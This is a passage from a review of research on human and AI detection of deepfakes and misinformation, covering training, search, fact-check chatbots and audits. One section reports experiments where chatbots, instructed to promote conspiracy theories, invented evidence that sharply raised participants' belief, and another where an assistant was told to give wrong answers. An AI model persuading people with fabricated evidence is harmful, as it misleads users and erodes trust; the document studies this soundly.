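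Tan and colleagues describe the 48.5% and 51.0% as indistinguishable from a coin toss. That is slightly too pessimistic, because a coin would also have flagged half of the genuine pictures, while people flagged only about a third. Even on the hardest generator, people flagged fakes 1.35 times as often as genuine pictures, which is a real but very weak signal.

On the three hardest generators, people and models were about equally good overall but made opposite mistakes. The models never called a genuine picture synthetic in 800 judgments, so their verdict of "synthetic" was strong evidence. But they accepted 94% of the pictures from Gemini 3 Pro Image, so their verdict of "real" was almost no evidence for a picture from that generator. A person's verdict was weak evidence either way. Three specialist detectors did worse than both groups, catching between 0% and 9% of the fakes.

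All four models missed the same 38.8% of the fakes, about four times the share expected if their errors were independent. People's errors correlated only weakly with any model's, but both people and models gave the wrong answer on 15.2% of the pictures.

People's confidence tracked their accuracy better than the models' did. People's accuracy rose from about 30% at the second-lowest confidence level to 82% at the highest, while GPT-5.1's fell from 65% at level five of seven to 29% at level seven. The comparison is a little unfair to the models, because six-sevenths of the pictures they judged were fake, so a habit of confidently answering "real" was bound to lower their accuracy at high confidence.

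Slower judgments were not more accurate. The fastest fifth, with a median time of 12 seconds, were 72% accurate, and the slowest fifth, at about two minutes, were 61% accurate. Hard pictures probably take longer to judge, so this doesn't show that judging quickly is better, but it does suggest that looking longer at a doubtful picture rarely resolves the doubt.

These results may not apply to everyone, because participants wrote 98% of their comments in Chinese and 69 of the 205 people who started the test did not finish it.

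### The cues people report

Participants in the legal-image study could explain their answers, and Tan and colleagues used an AI model to sort the 1,574 comments by type. Roughly one in five appealed to intuition ("looks real, but feels off") or everyday experience, which the models that judged the images almost never did. When GPT-5.1 judged a picture real, 96% of its explanations were stock phrases about natural textures and the absence of artifacts, compared with 14% of people's explanations.

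Participants sometimes used everyday experience to spot fakes that had no visible flaws. One synthetic picture showed burnt toast on a plate with freshly diced tomatoes. A participant judged it fake because nobody would serve burnt food that way, which is an internal plausibility check. All four models classified it as real with high confidence.

Looking for flaws also led people to reject genuine pictures. They called 51.3% of genuine receipts synthetic, the highest rate of any category, and their comments pointed to creases, warped paper and crooked text, which are often found on real receipts from thermal printers. People were already checking the text, so advice to look for garbled writing would not have helped. They also missed 43.1% of the fake pictures of damaged electronics. Someone who has never studied a real cracked circuit board may not know what errors to look for in a fake one.

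Comments show only what people say persuaded them. An experiment that varies what people can see and hear gives better evidence.

### How something is said and what is said

Groh, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues (2024), in *Human detection of political speech deepfakes across transcripts, audio, and video*, tested how well 2,215 recruited participants could detect fabricated speeches without AI help. They used 32 short speeches attributed to Donald Trump or Joe Biden, half of them fabricated. Each participant saw a given speech in one randomly chosen format, such as a transcript, a silent video or a video with sound. Voice actors spoke the fabricated lines in one experiment with 501 people, and software trained on the presidents' voices generated the audio in a later experiment with 1,006 people.

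| Format | Accuracy, voice actors | Accuracy, synthetic voices |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 57% | 58% |
| Silent video with subtitles | 69% | 62% |
| Audio only | 81% | 65% |
| Video with sound | 86% | 74% |

People could barely tell from the words alone whether a president had said them. They did much better when they could hear the voice, and better still when they could also see the face. Groh and colleagues conclude that people rely more on how something is said than on what is said.

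Judging how a speech sounds, a form of artifact detection, became less reliable when synthetic voices replaced actors. Accuracy on audio fell by 16 percentage points, while accuracy on transcripts did not change. Some of the drop may have another cause, since people in the earlier experiment knew that half the speeches were fake and learned the answer after each one. But in another experiment, people saw both kinds of fake video under the same conditions and caught 83% of those voiced by actors and 72% of those with synthetic voices.

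With the transcripts, participants could not look anything up, so they could judge plausibility only by their sense of what Trump or Biden would say. That sense can mislead. The genuine video that people most often got wrong was a recording of Barack Obama talking to Dmitry Medvedev near a live microphone, which was a surprising thing to overhear. The fake that fooled the most people showed Trump speaking about his phenomenal respect for women, a familiar thing for him to say. Searching for either quotation would have been a better test than relying on expectations.

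Genuine footage can also make a false voice more convincing. In one experiment, Groh and colleagues replaced half of the voices in real speeches with an actor's reading of the same words. People who only listened thought they heard the actor 55% of the time, compared with 45% for people who also watched the genuine video.

The participants in the earlier experiments all knew that their task was to spot fakes. In the last experiment, 200 participants answered only "What comes to mind?" after each speech. They voiced suspicion about 32.4% of the fake videos and 6% of the genuine ones. For audio the figures were 13.0% and 8.6%, and for transcripts 7.3% and 4.8%. Participants who had not been told to look for fakes therefore voiced no suspicion about 87% of the fake audio, and most people hear voice messages without looking for fakes.

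### What flaws do to belief

Noticing a flaw in a video is different from disbelieving its message. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues (2026) made an educational video in which an actor explains viruses, then damaged it in various ways without changing what the actor said. In each of three experiments in 2023, over 300 Americans watched the video and rated how accurate, authentic and believable it was on a seven-point scale.

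Ghosting, a faint copy of the picture laid over itself, lowered the average rating from 6.2 to 5.8 in one experiment. Another showed no reliable difference between the undamaged version and versions with weaker ghosting, an echo or a one-second sound delay. In the third experiment, some people saw a synthetic face, some heard a synthetic voice, and some got both. Only the combination reliably lowered the rating, from 6.18 to 5.64.

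These effects are small. Of the people who watched the version with both the synthetic face and the synthetic voice, 54% said that someone had digitally altered the video, yet the group still rated it well above the middle of the scale. This was sensible, because everything the actor said about viruses was true. The same response would be dangerous with a fabricated speech, where the alteration changes what the speaker seems to have said.

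Flaws also make genuine videos somewhat less credible. Ghosting has nothing to do with deception, and 14% of the people who saw the genuine video in the third experiment thought someone had altered it. In all three experiments, people who suspected alteration gave lower ratings. Viewers would presumably also trust a witness's video less if it came from a bad phone camera. The evidence is limited, though, because each experiment used one video and the deepfake tools were from 2023.

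### Teaching people to look for flaws

Training seems to help, at least for a while. Diel and colleagues pooled experiments on improving detection and found an average accuracy of 65%, although some of these experiments gave people AI support. Stockner and colleagues found an average of 62% in the similar experiments they pooled. But Somoray (2025), in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*, describes the results of training as mixed.

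Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, compared five kinds of short training. They recruited 1,200 Americans and analyzed data from 1,112 of them. One group read five tips about typical errors: malformed hands, an overly perfect look, objects that couldn't work, wrong shadows or reflections, and scenes that make no cultural or historical sense. A second group read the same tips with an example picture for each. A third played a timed game of finding these errors. A fourth judged ten images and learned after each whether they were right, and a fifth read how image generators work. Everyone, including an untrained group, then judged ten fake and five genuine images. The researchers later repeated the study with 600 new recruits.

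| Training | Fakes caught | Genuine accepted | Balanced accuracy | Fakes caught, repeat | Genuine accepted, repeat | Balanced accuracy, repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 84% | 73% | 68% | 83% | 76% |
| Written tips | 69% | 83% | 76% | 80% | 78% | 79% |
| Tips with pictures | 74% | 80% | 77% | 81% | 83% | 82% |
| Game | 66% | 81% | 74% | 78% | 75% | 76% |
| Practice with feedback | 60% | 84% | 72% | 69% | 85% | 77% |
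| How generators work | 64% | 84% | 74% | 72% | 80% | 76% |

Tips with pictures worked best, raising the share of fakes caught by 13 percentage points in both studies. Knowing how generators work and doing ten rounds of practice without tips each made little difference.

Geissler and colleagues say that the training improved detection, but their evidence doesn't establish their claim that it also maintained trust in genuine images. In the main study, people who saw the illustrated tips accepted 80.0% of genuine images, compared with 84.0% for the untrained group. The researchers had planned to count a difference of under five points as no real change, but the confidence interval ran from a gain of about 1 point to a loss of about 9, so the test was inconclusive. The repeat study found no loss for the illustrated tips, but the game made people clearly more suspicious of genuine images.

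The size of the loss affects how reliable a verdict is. In the main study, a verdict of "fake" had a likelihood ratio of 3.8 without training and 3.7 after the illustrated tips. People said "fake" more often after the tips, but that verdict was no more reliable. Their "real" verdicts became more reliable because they missed fewer fakes. In the repeat, both kinds of verdict became more reliable.

The gains may not last. Two weeks after the main study, people who had seen the illustrated tips caught 68% of fakes and the untrained group caught 64%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the repeat study, the gap was still about 9 points. The example pictures came mostly from the 2023 image generator DALL-E 3 and had obvious mistakes, such as merged hands and a floating saucer. Nobody tested whether the tips help people spot images from generators that no longer make those mistakes,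 and the legal-image results suggest that many fakes now contain few visible mistakes.

### Teaching people to check the context

In a 2019 study, Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew of Stanford watched ten historians, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on the site, where logos and official-looking addresses often fooled them. The fact-checkers quickly opened new tabs to see what others said about the site, and reached better conclusions in much less time. Wineburg and McGrew call this lateral reading. They and their colleagues later tested it in a school district's government classes, where students who had six lessons in the method improved more than other students at judging online sources. Neither study used fabricated images.

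Much public advice tells people to search online without explaining how. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested that advice in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (2023), which reports five experiments run between late 2019 and late 2021. Americans judged popular news articles, usually within three days of publication, with or without instructions to search online first. Six professional fact-checkers rated the same articles, and the researchers treated their most common verdict as correct.

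Searching made people more likely to believe false articles in all five experiments. In the second, people judged an article before and after searching. Of those who had correctly called a false article false, 17.6% changed their answer to "true", while only 5.8% of those who had wrongly believed it changed their answer to "false".

Searching also raised belief in true articles, so its effect on discernment is less clear. The table shows the change in belief for true articles minus the change for false ones.

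| Experiment | Change in belief, false articles | Change in belief, true articles | Change in discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups | +5.7 points | +7.2 | +1.5 |
| 2. Same people, before and after | +7.1 | +2.1 | −5.0 |
| 3. As 2, months after publication | +6.6 | +4.7 | −1.9 |
| 4. As 2, COVID-19 articles | +6.7 | +3.0 | −3.7 |
| 5. Separate groups, Google required | +10.7 | +15 | +4.3 |

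Discernment was slightly higher among people who searched than among separate groups who didn't, but it fell when people searched after giving an answer. Some of these differences may be noise. The safest interpretation is that searching mostly made people more likely to believe whatever they had read. Belief rose much more for true stories from low-quality outlets than for true stories from mainstream ones, as one would expect if search results make any story look better supported.

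Aslett and colleagues blame data voids, the gaps in reliable coverage that also affect chatbots. In the fifth experiment, a browser extension recorded what people typed and what Google returned. Of the people who searched about a false article, 38% saw at least one unreliable news site in the results, compared with 15% of those who searched about a true one. People who saw only very reliable sources were no more likely to believe a false article than people who hadn't searched.

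The results depended heavily on the search terms. When people pasted in a false article's headline or web address, 77% of searches returned an unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable site, but 63% of searches for "engineered famine" did. Reliable outlets do not use the phrase, so searching for it returned mainly pages by people who believed the claim.

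Pasting headlines can't be the whole explanation. Only about 9% of searches used a pasted headline, which implies that these made up roughly a quarter of the searches that returned an unreliable result. The link between bad results and false belief is also a correlation, and people who type a conspiracy theorist's phrase may already lean toward the theory.

In *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* (2023), by contrast, 104 people rated misleading videos less credible after searching online than before. The topic can't explain the difference, because the fourth experiment by Aslett and colleagues also concerned COVID-19. However, the YouTube viewers doubted the videos from the start, and people who already have doubts may search for different things.

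Lateral reading and plain searching differ mainly in what people look for. Someone who searches for a headline checks whether anyone else has the story, and a network of unreliable sites can always supply matching stories. A lateral reader checks who runs the site and what others think of it, which is harder for the site's owners to control. This plausibly explains why lateral reading helps and plain searching often doesn't, but Aslett and colleagues didn't test lateral reading and say only that it deserves further testing.

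The same distinction probably applies to pictures. Searching for a fabricated picture's caption will find other accounts repeating it. Searching for the picture's earliest copy, or for what the fire department said that morning, is much less likely to lead to people who already believe the caption.

### When politicians call true reports fake

Teaching people to be suspicious could also help liars. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments, with more than 15,000 American adults, that tested whether politicians gain by calling true reports fake. Each participant learned of one of four real scandals, usually from a text report, though two of the experiments also used video. Some then read a reply in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

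The replies either stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more or blamed political opponents and invited supporters to rally. Spain's foreign minister gave a reply like the first kind in 2017, when he answered pictures of police violence in Catalonia by saying that he had seen fake photos.

Both replies raised support for the politician among supporters of both parties when the scandal was reported in text, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed when the scandal was on video, except in one experiment, where blaming opponents still helped.

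The liar's dividend may have little to do with fear of fakes. In some comparisons, a denial that didn't mention misinformation worked about as well as a claim that the story was fake. Schiff and colleagues also found that such claims did not consistently reduce belief in the scandal and generally did not reduce trust in the media. People may have been excusing a politician they liked rather than changing their minds about what happened. In one experiment, a fact-check removed the gain in support.

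Calling a story a deepfake was least effective against video, the medium for which the excuse makes most sense. This is mildly good news for anyone who shares Rini's worry that people will stop trusting recordings. But the experiments predate the generators that fooled the DF26 volunteers, and Fallis argues that video becomes weaker evidence as convincing fakes become common. The experiments also didn't test audio on its own, although leaked recordings of private conversations are often audio only. An American mayor, Jim Fouts, had already called tapes of himself "phony, engineered" after experts confirmed that they were real.

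## Experiments on people judging with AI help

People who cannot tell whether a video or headline is genuine can ask a detector or a chatbot. In experiments, AI help generally makes people more accurate when the AI is right and less accurate when it is wrong, and most people don't notice its mistakes. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how often the AI errs, but some of the most encouraging studies used an AI that was almost never wrong.

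### Predictions and explanations

In *Deepfake detection by human crowds, machines, and machine-informed crowds* (2022), Groh and colleagues tested 15,016 people on deepfakes and authentic videos. In one part of the study, 9,492 people gave an answer, saw a leading detector's estimate of how likely the video was to be fake, and could then change their answer. According to figures in *Diverse Misinformation* (2022), they were right 66% of the time alone and 73% after seeing the estimate. The detector alone was right 65% of the time.

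Combining people's judgments with the detector's worked because the two made different kinds of mistakes. But when the detector's estimate was wrong, seeing it often made people less accurate. A viewer shown only a number has no evidence to check and can only decide whether to trust it.

These participants also knew that they were looking for deepfakes. *Diverse Misinformation* surveyed people who did not know to look for them, found that they were right only 51% of the time, and called for tests of whether a detector helps such people.

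In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) compared chatbot explanations with the kind of passages a search engine returns. They gave 80 people 20 claims each, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to fool readers. One group of 16 saw only the claims. Each of the other groups also saw either ten Wikipedia passages, a verdict and short explanation that GPT-3.5 wrote from those passages, GPT-3.5's arguments for both sides, or the passages and the explanation together.

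GPT-3.5 judged 78% of the claims correctly. The table shows how often people were right on those claims and on the ones GPT-3.5 got wrong.

| What people saw | GPT-3.5 right | GPT-3.5 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Arguments for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, people who read explanations were about as accurate as people who read passages (74% and 73%, against 59% for people who saw only the claim), and they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But on the claims that GPT-3.5 got wrong, people who read its explanation did worse than people with no help. Explanation readers were 87% accurate when GPT-3.5 was right and 35% accurate when it was wrong. Each group had only 16 members, so the exact figures are rough, but that gap is too large to be noise.

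People who saw arguments both for and against a claim were misled less by wrong explanations, but they were less accurate when a single explanation would have been right. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third in baseball history for wins as a manager. GPT-3.5 gave his correct rank, fifth, in its argument against the claim but repeated the false rank in its argument for it, and some participants believed the false one.

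In 41% of the cases where people resisted a wrong explanation, they did so because it contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 labeled as false a true claim about where Charles Evans Hughes died and was buried, then listed facts that confirmed it. Newer models probably contradict themselves less often, so readers would have fewer chances to catch errors this way.

### Fact checks of headlines

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), DeVerna, Yan and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans the same 40 political headlines, half true and half false. Some participants said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. The researchers randomly assigned people in both groups to see no fact check, one written by people, one written by ChatGPT 3.5, or a button that revealed the ChatGPT fact check.

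ChatGPT labeled 18 of the 20 false headlines false and gave uncertain answers on the other two. It did much worse on the true headlines, labeling three true and four false and giving uncertain answers on 13.

People who had to see ChatGPT's fact checks scored 4.5 points lower on discernment, the gap between belief in true and in false headlines, than people who saw none. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 10 points to a gain of 1, so the safest reading is that the fact checks didn't help. Fact checks written by people raised discernment by 18 points. Nearly all of that gain came from belief in true headlines, which rose by 15.6 points, while belief in false ones hardly changed. Fact checks therefore helped most by confirming true stories, which ChatGPT did for three headlines out of 20.

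Belief in the true headlines that ChatGPT labeled false fell by 12.75 points, and belief in the false headlines it was unsure about rose by 9.12 points. A few errors like these can cancel a benefit because each headline makes up one-twentieth of the average for its type. If four true headlines each lose 12.75 points, discernment falls by 2.55 points.

| Headlines | ChatGPT's verdict | Number | Change in belief | Effect on discernment |
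|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | 3 | +3.3 | +0.5 |
| True | Unsure | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| True | False | 4 | −12.75 | −2.55 |
| False | False | 18 | −3.3 | +3.0 |
| False | Unsure | 2 | +9.12 | −0.9 |
| Total | | 40 | | about 0 |

Bad verdicts on six headlines would cancel good verdicts on 21. The actual result was slightly worse, since those six headlines account for about 3.5 of the 4.5 points lost and the other 34 together produced no gain.

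People who could choose whether to see ChatGPT's fact checks opened slightly more than half of them. Those who opened them were 29 percentage points more likely to believe false headlines that ChatGPT had correctly labeled false. The fact checks may not have caused this, because the people who opened them may already have been more inclined to believe the headlines. The randomized comparison between groups found that offering the choice had almost no effect.

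ChatGPT 3.5 is an old model, and its uncertain answers often stated that it had no information about the event. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) tested a newer one, GPT-5.1, with live web search. The 705 American participants rated how much they trusted eight political headlines, a balanced mix of true and false. They then asked the chatbot at least one question about each headline and rated the headline again. The chatbot began with a verdict of true, false or unverifiable, and its instructions required it to cite at least three sources.

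The researchers made two versions, one limited to left-leaning outlets such as MSNBC and the other to right-leaning ones such as Breitbart, and told each to reflect its outlets' viewpoint. In one experiment, 412 people used both versions, and in another, 293 people chose one.

Participants' trust in true headlines rose and their trust in false ones fell, even when the chatbot's politics were opposed to their own. Politics mattered only for true headlines from the other side, which gained less trust when the chatbot also seemed to be from that side. Wrong and inconclusive answers from the chatbot also changed participants' trust. Nobody in these experiments rated the headlines twice without a chatbot, so rating them a second time could explain part of the change. It probably doesn't explain much, because it would have to raise trust in true headlines and lower it in false ones.

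A chatbot that can look things up seems to avoid the main failing of ChatGPT 3.5, its inability to confirm true news, but people still follow the chatbot when it is wrong.

### Dialogues about conspiracy theories

The strongest evidence of benefit comes from conversations. For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it, rated their belief from 0 to 100, and had a three-round conversation of about eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo. The researchers instructed the model to argue against the theory by addressing the participant's own reasons. A randomly chosen control group talked with the model about something unrelated, such as whether dogs are better than cats.

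Belief fell 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group in one experiment and 12.3 points more in another, or about 20% of its starting level. In the first experiment, 27% of the treatment group ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was just as large two months later. It was smaller, but still present, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

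A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the AI's claims and rated 127 true and one misleading. Only 1.2% of participants named a conspiracy that had really happened, such as the CIA's MK-Ultra program. Their belief in it rose by an average of 6.5 points, but the confidence interval runs from −39 to +52, so the experiment provides very little evidence about true beliefs. Because almost every belief discussed was false, an AI that talked people out of their beliefs would look good even if it could not tell true from false.

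A later experiment tested which part of the conversation produces the effect. According to the abstract of *Just the facts*, researchers assigned 1,297 people to eight versions of the dialogue with GPT-4. The effect persisted when they told people the AI aimed to change their minds, when the AI gave facts without trying to persuade, and when it was brief. The effect disappeared only when they instructed the AI to persuade without offering counterevidence.

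Whether people know they are talking to an AI seems to matter less. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the dialogues work even when people think the AI is a human. *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* reports a trial with a control group and two groups whose chatbots were labeled "AI" or "human". According to its title, the chatbots work despite people seeing them as AI, not because of it.

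If facts persuade people, invented facts might persuade them equally well. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the AI to argue for or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

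| Model | Told to argue against | Told to argue for |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | −12.1 | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | −12.9 | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | −11.0 | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −17.1 | +23.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −25.3 | +16.1 |
| Grok 4 | −18.5 | +20.9 |

Unless the researchers required accuracy, the models were about as good at spreading false beliefs as at correcting them. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behavior rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence. In the two experiments where GPT-4o was not instructed to be accurate, people also rated the arguments for the conspiracies as stronger than the arguments against them.

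GPT-5.2 was an exception. When the researchers told it to argue for a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and belief fell by 14 points on average. The accuracy instruction worked on GPT-4o partly in the same way, since about 15% of the conversations with that instruction did not promote the theory.

The researchers also rebutted the false claims in a second conversation with the misled participants straight afterwards. Belief then fell below its starting level, to 10% for the aircraft theory. This is encouraging, but people whom a chatbot misleads at home will not usually get a correction so soon.

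Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, an AI arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points, depending on the experiment. An AI can mislead by choosing true facts and leaving out their context, and a person who checks each fact separately will find nothing wrong.

### Four weeks with an assistant

Most of these experiments measured belief in the item under discussion. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, asked whether people also get better at judging new items by themselves. Their participants came for sessions in weeks 0, 2 and 4. In each session they:

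1. judged four pairs of a headline and an image, two real and two AI-generated, without help
2. discussed the same four with a chatbot built on GPT-4o, with web search, and judged them again
3. judged new items without help

The researchers recruited 105 people in the United States and Britain, but 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, which left 67.

Accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points with the chatbot. But when people judged new items immediately after using it, their accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. The researchers call this a "dependency paradox", in which AI help undermines people's own judgment.

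The 21 points depend on an unusual choice of items. The researchers ran 55 items through the chatbot and removed the six it misjudged. The chatbot was therefore close to perfect on the remaining 49, which it would not be on unfamiliar news. Participants followed it closely, changing a wrong first answer in 81% of conversations and keeping a right one in 99%.

These rates allow a rough estimate of how the six items might have affected the average gain. Together with the 21-point gain, they imply that people were right about 73% of the time before the conversation. If people had followed wrong verdicts as readily as right ones, their accuracy on the six items would have fallen from 73% to about 14%, and the average gain over all 55 items would have been about 13 points. People might have found wrong arguments less convincing, but the published gain is clearly an upper limit for an assistant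 that makes mistakes.

The decline is harder to interpret because, as Rani and colleagues acknowledge, no control group judged the same news on the same schedule without AI. People who used the chatbot did worse at the end of the third session than at the end of the first, but this doesn't show that the chatbot was the cause. Participants may have tried less hard at the end of a third 40-minute session. The fakes in week 4 may also have been harder, since the study had only 49 items.

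Both scores behind the 15.3-point figure were taken right after a conversation with the chatbot, so the figure also doesn't measure a loss of lasting skill. A better measure is people's score at the start of each session, after two weeks without the chatbot. That score was 6.8 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, with a confidence interval from a fall of 15.3 to a gain of 1.7. This is compatible with a real loss of skill or with none, and gives no sign that people were learning.

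The drop after AI use came almost entirely from fakes. Recall on fakes fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. If people had merely become more willing to answer "real", their accuracy on real items would have risen. So either they had become worse at telling real from fake, or the later fakes were more convincing. Only a control group could show which.

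Participants' impressions were unreliable. Eighteen of the 67 were skeptical at first but came to feel that the chatbot was teaching them to check news. One said it had given them the habit of cross-referencing several credible sources.

A chatbot's conversational style may affect how well people spot fakes. When the chatbot asked guiding questions, people tended to do slightly worse on fakes during the conversation but better on new fakes afterwards. Rani and colleagues compared 21 such strategies on a small sample, so some would correlate with accuracy by chance. Guiding questions are still reasonable to test, because users get no practice when the chatbot gives them the answer.

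### An assistant that began to give wrong answers

In *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content*, Møller, Pierri and colleagues (2026) gave 917 people in the United States and Britain three rounds of questions about news clips on the 2025 Louvre robbery, the Olympic Games and the loss of the Titan submersible. One group had only the videos. Another also had an assistant, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which could process the videos. A third group had the same assistant, but to measure how people respond to errors, the researchers instructed it to give plausible wrong answers in the last round. It did so more than 90% of the time.

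The task was to find facts in the clips, not to judge whether the clips were authentic, but it is still a good test of whether people check an AI's answer when the evidence is one click away.

Among people who had not watched the part of the video with the answer, those with the misleading assistant were right about 20% of the time, 29 to 32 percentage points less than those with no AI. Among people who had watched it, the gap was only 5 to 9 points. Because participants chose whether to watch, the difference could partly reflect how careful they were, but people who have seen the answer also have a good reason to reject a wrong one.

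Average confidence was about 4.5 out of 5 in every group. People who got a false answer from the assistant were about as sure of it as people who found the right answer in the video.

A minority of people became suspicious. On short clips, people asked the assistant and then checked the video for 8% of answers with the helpful version and 16% with the misleading one. On longer clips, the share rose from 10% to 14%. People also relied on the assistant alone more often as the rounds went on. They seem to have learned from two rounds of good answers to stop checking, just before the answers became misleading.

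### When help turns into harm

If a right answer from the AI raises a person's accuracy by G points and a wrong answer lowers it by L points, AI help improves accuracy overall only when the share of right answers is above L / (G + L). The table shows this calculation for the experiments that measured both effects.

| Comparison | Gain when AI is right | Loss when AI is wrong | AI accuracy needed |
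|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues, explanation or nothing | 26 | 14 | 35% |
| Si and colleagues, explanation or passages | 8 | 19 | 70% |
| Møller and colleagues, short clip not watched | 27 | 29 | 52% |
| Møller and colleagues, short clip watched | 3 | 9 | 75% |
| Møller and colleagues, long clip not watched | 35 | 32 | 48% |
| Møller and colleagues, long clip watched | 7 | 5 | 42% |

The thresholds are approximate, particularly where the gains are small, but they show that an assistant should be compared with what a person would do without it. Someone who would only have guessed can benefit from a mediocre assistant, but someone who would have read the sources needs a much better one. Most people who want to check a suspicious video could look for other footage or an official statement, so the higher thresholds are probably the relevant ones. In the tests on fabricated crisis videos,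 the best general model had a balanced accuracy of 63%.

An average error rate can also hide the errors that matter. ChatGPT 3.5 caught 90% of false headlines but still did harm through its treatment of true ones. A user needs to know how often the AI is wrong on items like the one in question, and that rate is likely to be higher than usual for very recent events.

How an AI expresses doubt matters just as much, because an uncertain answer can still affect what people believe. ChatGPT 3.5's uncertain replies often began with phrases like "It is possible that", which readers might easily take as mild support for a false headline. GPT-5.1's inconclusive answers also changed how much people trusted the news. Nobody seems to have tested which wording leaves people's beliefs unchanged.

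Another way to handle doubt is to use it to decide who judges the item. For *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues built an AI at Google DeepMind that checks sentences written by chatbots. It splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, selects quotations and gives a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times on each of 1,918 sentences and used the share of runs that gave the most common verdict as its confidence.

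The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%. Giving those 280 to people and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. When the people saw evidence that the AI had found, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) also recommends combining independent judgments from people and AI instead of showing people the AI's advice. In its re-analysis of the headline experiment, ChatGPT 3.5 was right on only 52% of headlines, counting uncertain answers as errors. If the judgments are separate, a wrong AI answer can outvote a person but cannot change their mind. This approach suits a platform or newsroom better than someone alone with a phone, who would have to combine the two answers themselves.

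The form of AI help also affects how well people judge. Jain and colleagues tested ten forms of help on the low-confidence sentences. Showing the AI's verdict, explanation or confidence score made people rely on the AI too much. Showing only the search results and selected quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. This agrees with the earlier result that, on claims GPT-3.5 misjudged, people were 54% accurate with Wikipedia passages and 35% accurate with GPT-3.5's explanations.

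Evidence protects people only if they read it and it is selected fairly. When GPT-3.5 had misjudged a claim, adding passages to its explanation raised people's accuracy from 35% to 43%, but the gain could have been due to chance, and people who saw only the passages did better. A list of sources does not protect people if a chatbot picked them to favor one side or a forger planted the pages.

As the raters in the DeepMind study gained practice, search results and quotations stopped improving their accuracy, and help that included a verdict began to lower it. A newsroom that tests an assistant on new staff may therefore get a result that no longer holds once those staff are experienced.

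## Audits of chatbots and detection tools in public use

Whether AI help makes people more accurate depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong about the things they ask. Journalists and fact-checkers have tested this by giving real and fabricated items to publicly available chatbots and detectors, and have found many serious failures. But they often choose items because they are false or hard to check, so an audit's failure rate isn't the rate an ordinary user would see. Records of what people ask chatbots on social media are closer to ordinary use, though most of those requests are about written claims.

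### Sora videos with and without the logo

Chomnalez and Marchl (2026), in *AI Fools Itself*, describe NewsGuard's audit of Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini. They used Sora to make 20 videos, each presenting a claim NewsGuard had already recorded as false. Sora stamps its videos with a small logo that moves around the frame, and they used a free online tool to remove it from a copy of each video. They uploaded both versions to each chatbot and asked "is this real" and "is this AI-generated", which gave 40 answers per chatbot for each version.

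| Chatbot | Failed, logo removed | Failed, logo visible | Told the user it could not detect AI content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | 95% | 30% | 13% |
| ChatGPT | 92.5% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Gemini | 78% | 0% | 10% |

One video appeared to show an immigration agent arresting a six-year-old. Without the logo, ChatGPT and Gemini both said the incident matched or was confirmed by "news sources", and placed it at the US-Mexico border. All three chatbots accepted as real a video of a Delta Air Lines employee removing a passenger for wearing a "Make America Great Again" hat. The logo did not always help Grok, which described a clip about Pakistan sending fighter jets to Iran as a segment from "Sora News", an outlet that does not exist.

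When the logo was visible, the chatbots usually cited it and seemed to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the claim. Those searches would have been just as useful without the logo. Since NewsGuard already knew all 20 claims were false, evidence against many of them was probably online.

The failure rates should be treated with some caution because NewsGuard counted refusals to answer as failures and did not report them separately. A user who gets no answer is better off than one who is told that a fake is real. The 40 answers also cover only 20 videos, and Grok and ChatGPT differed by a single answer. More importantly, the test included no genuine videos, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

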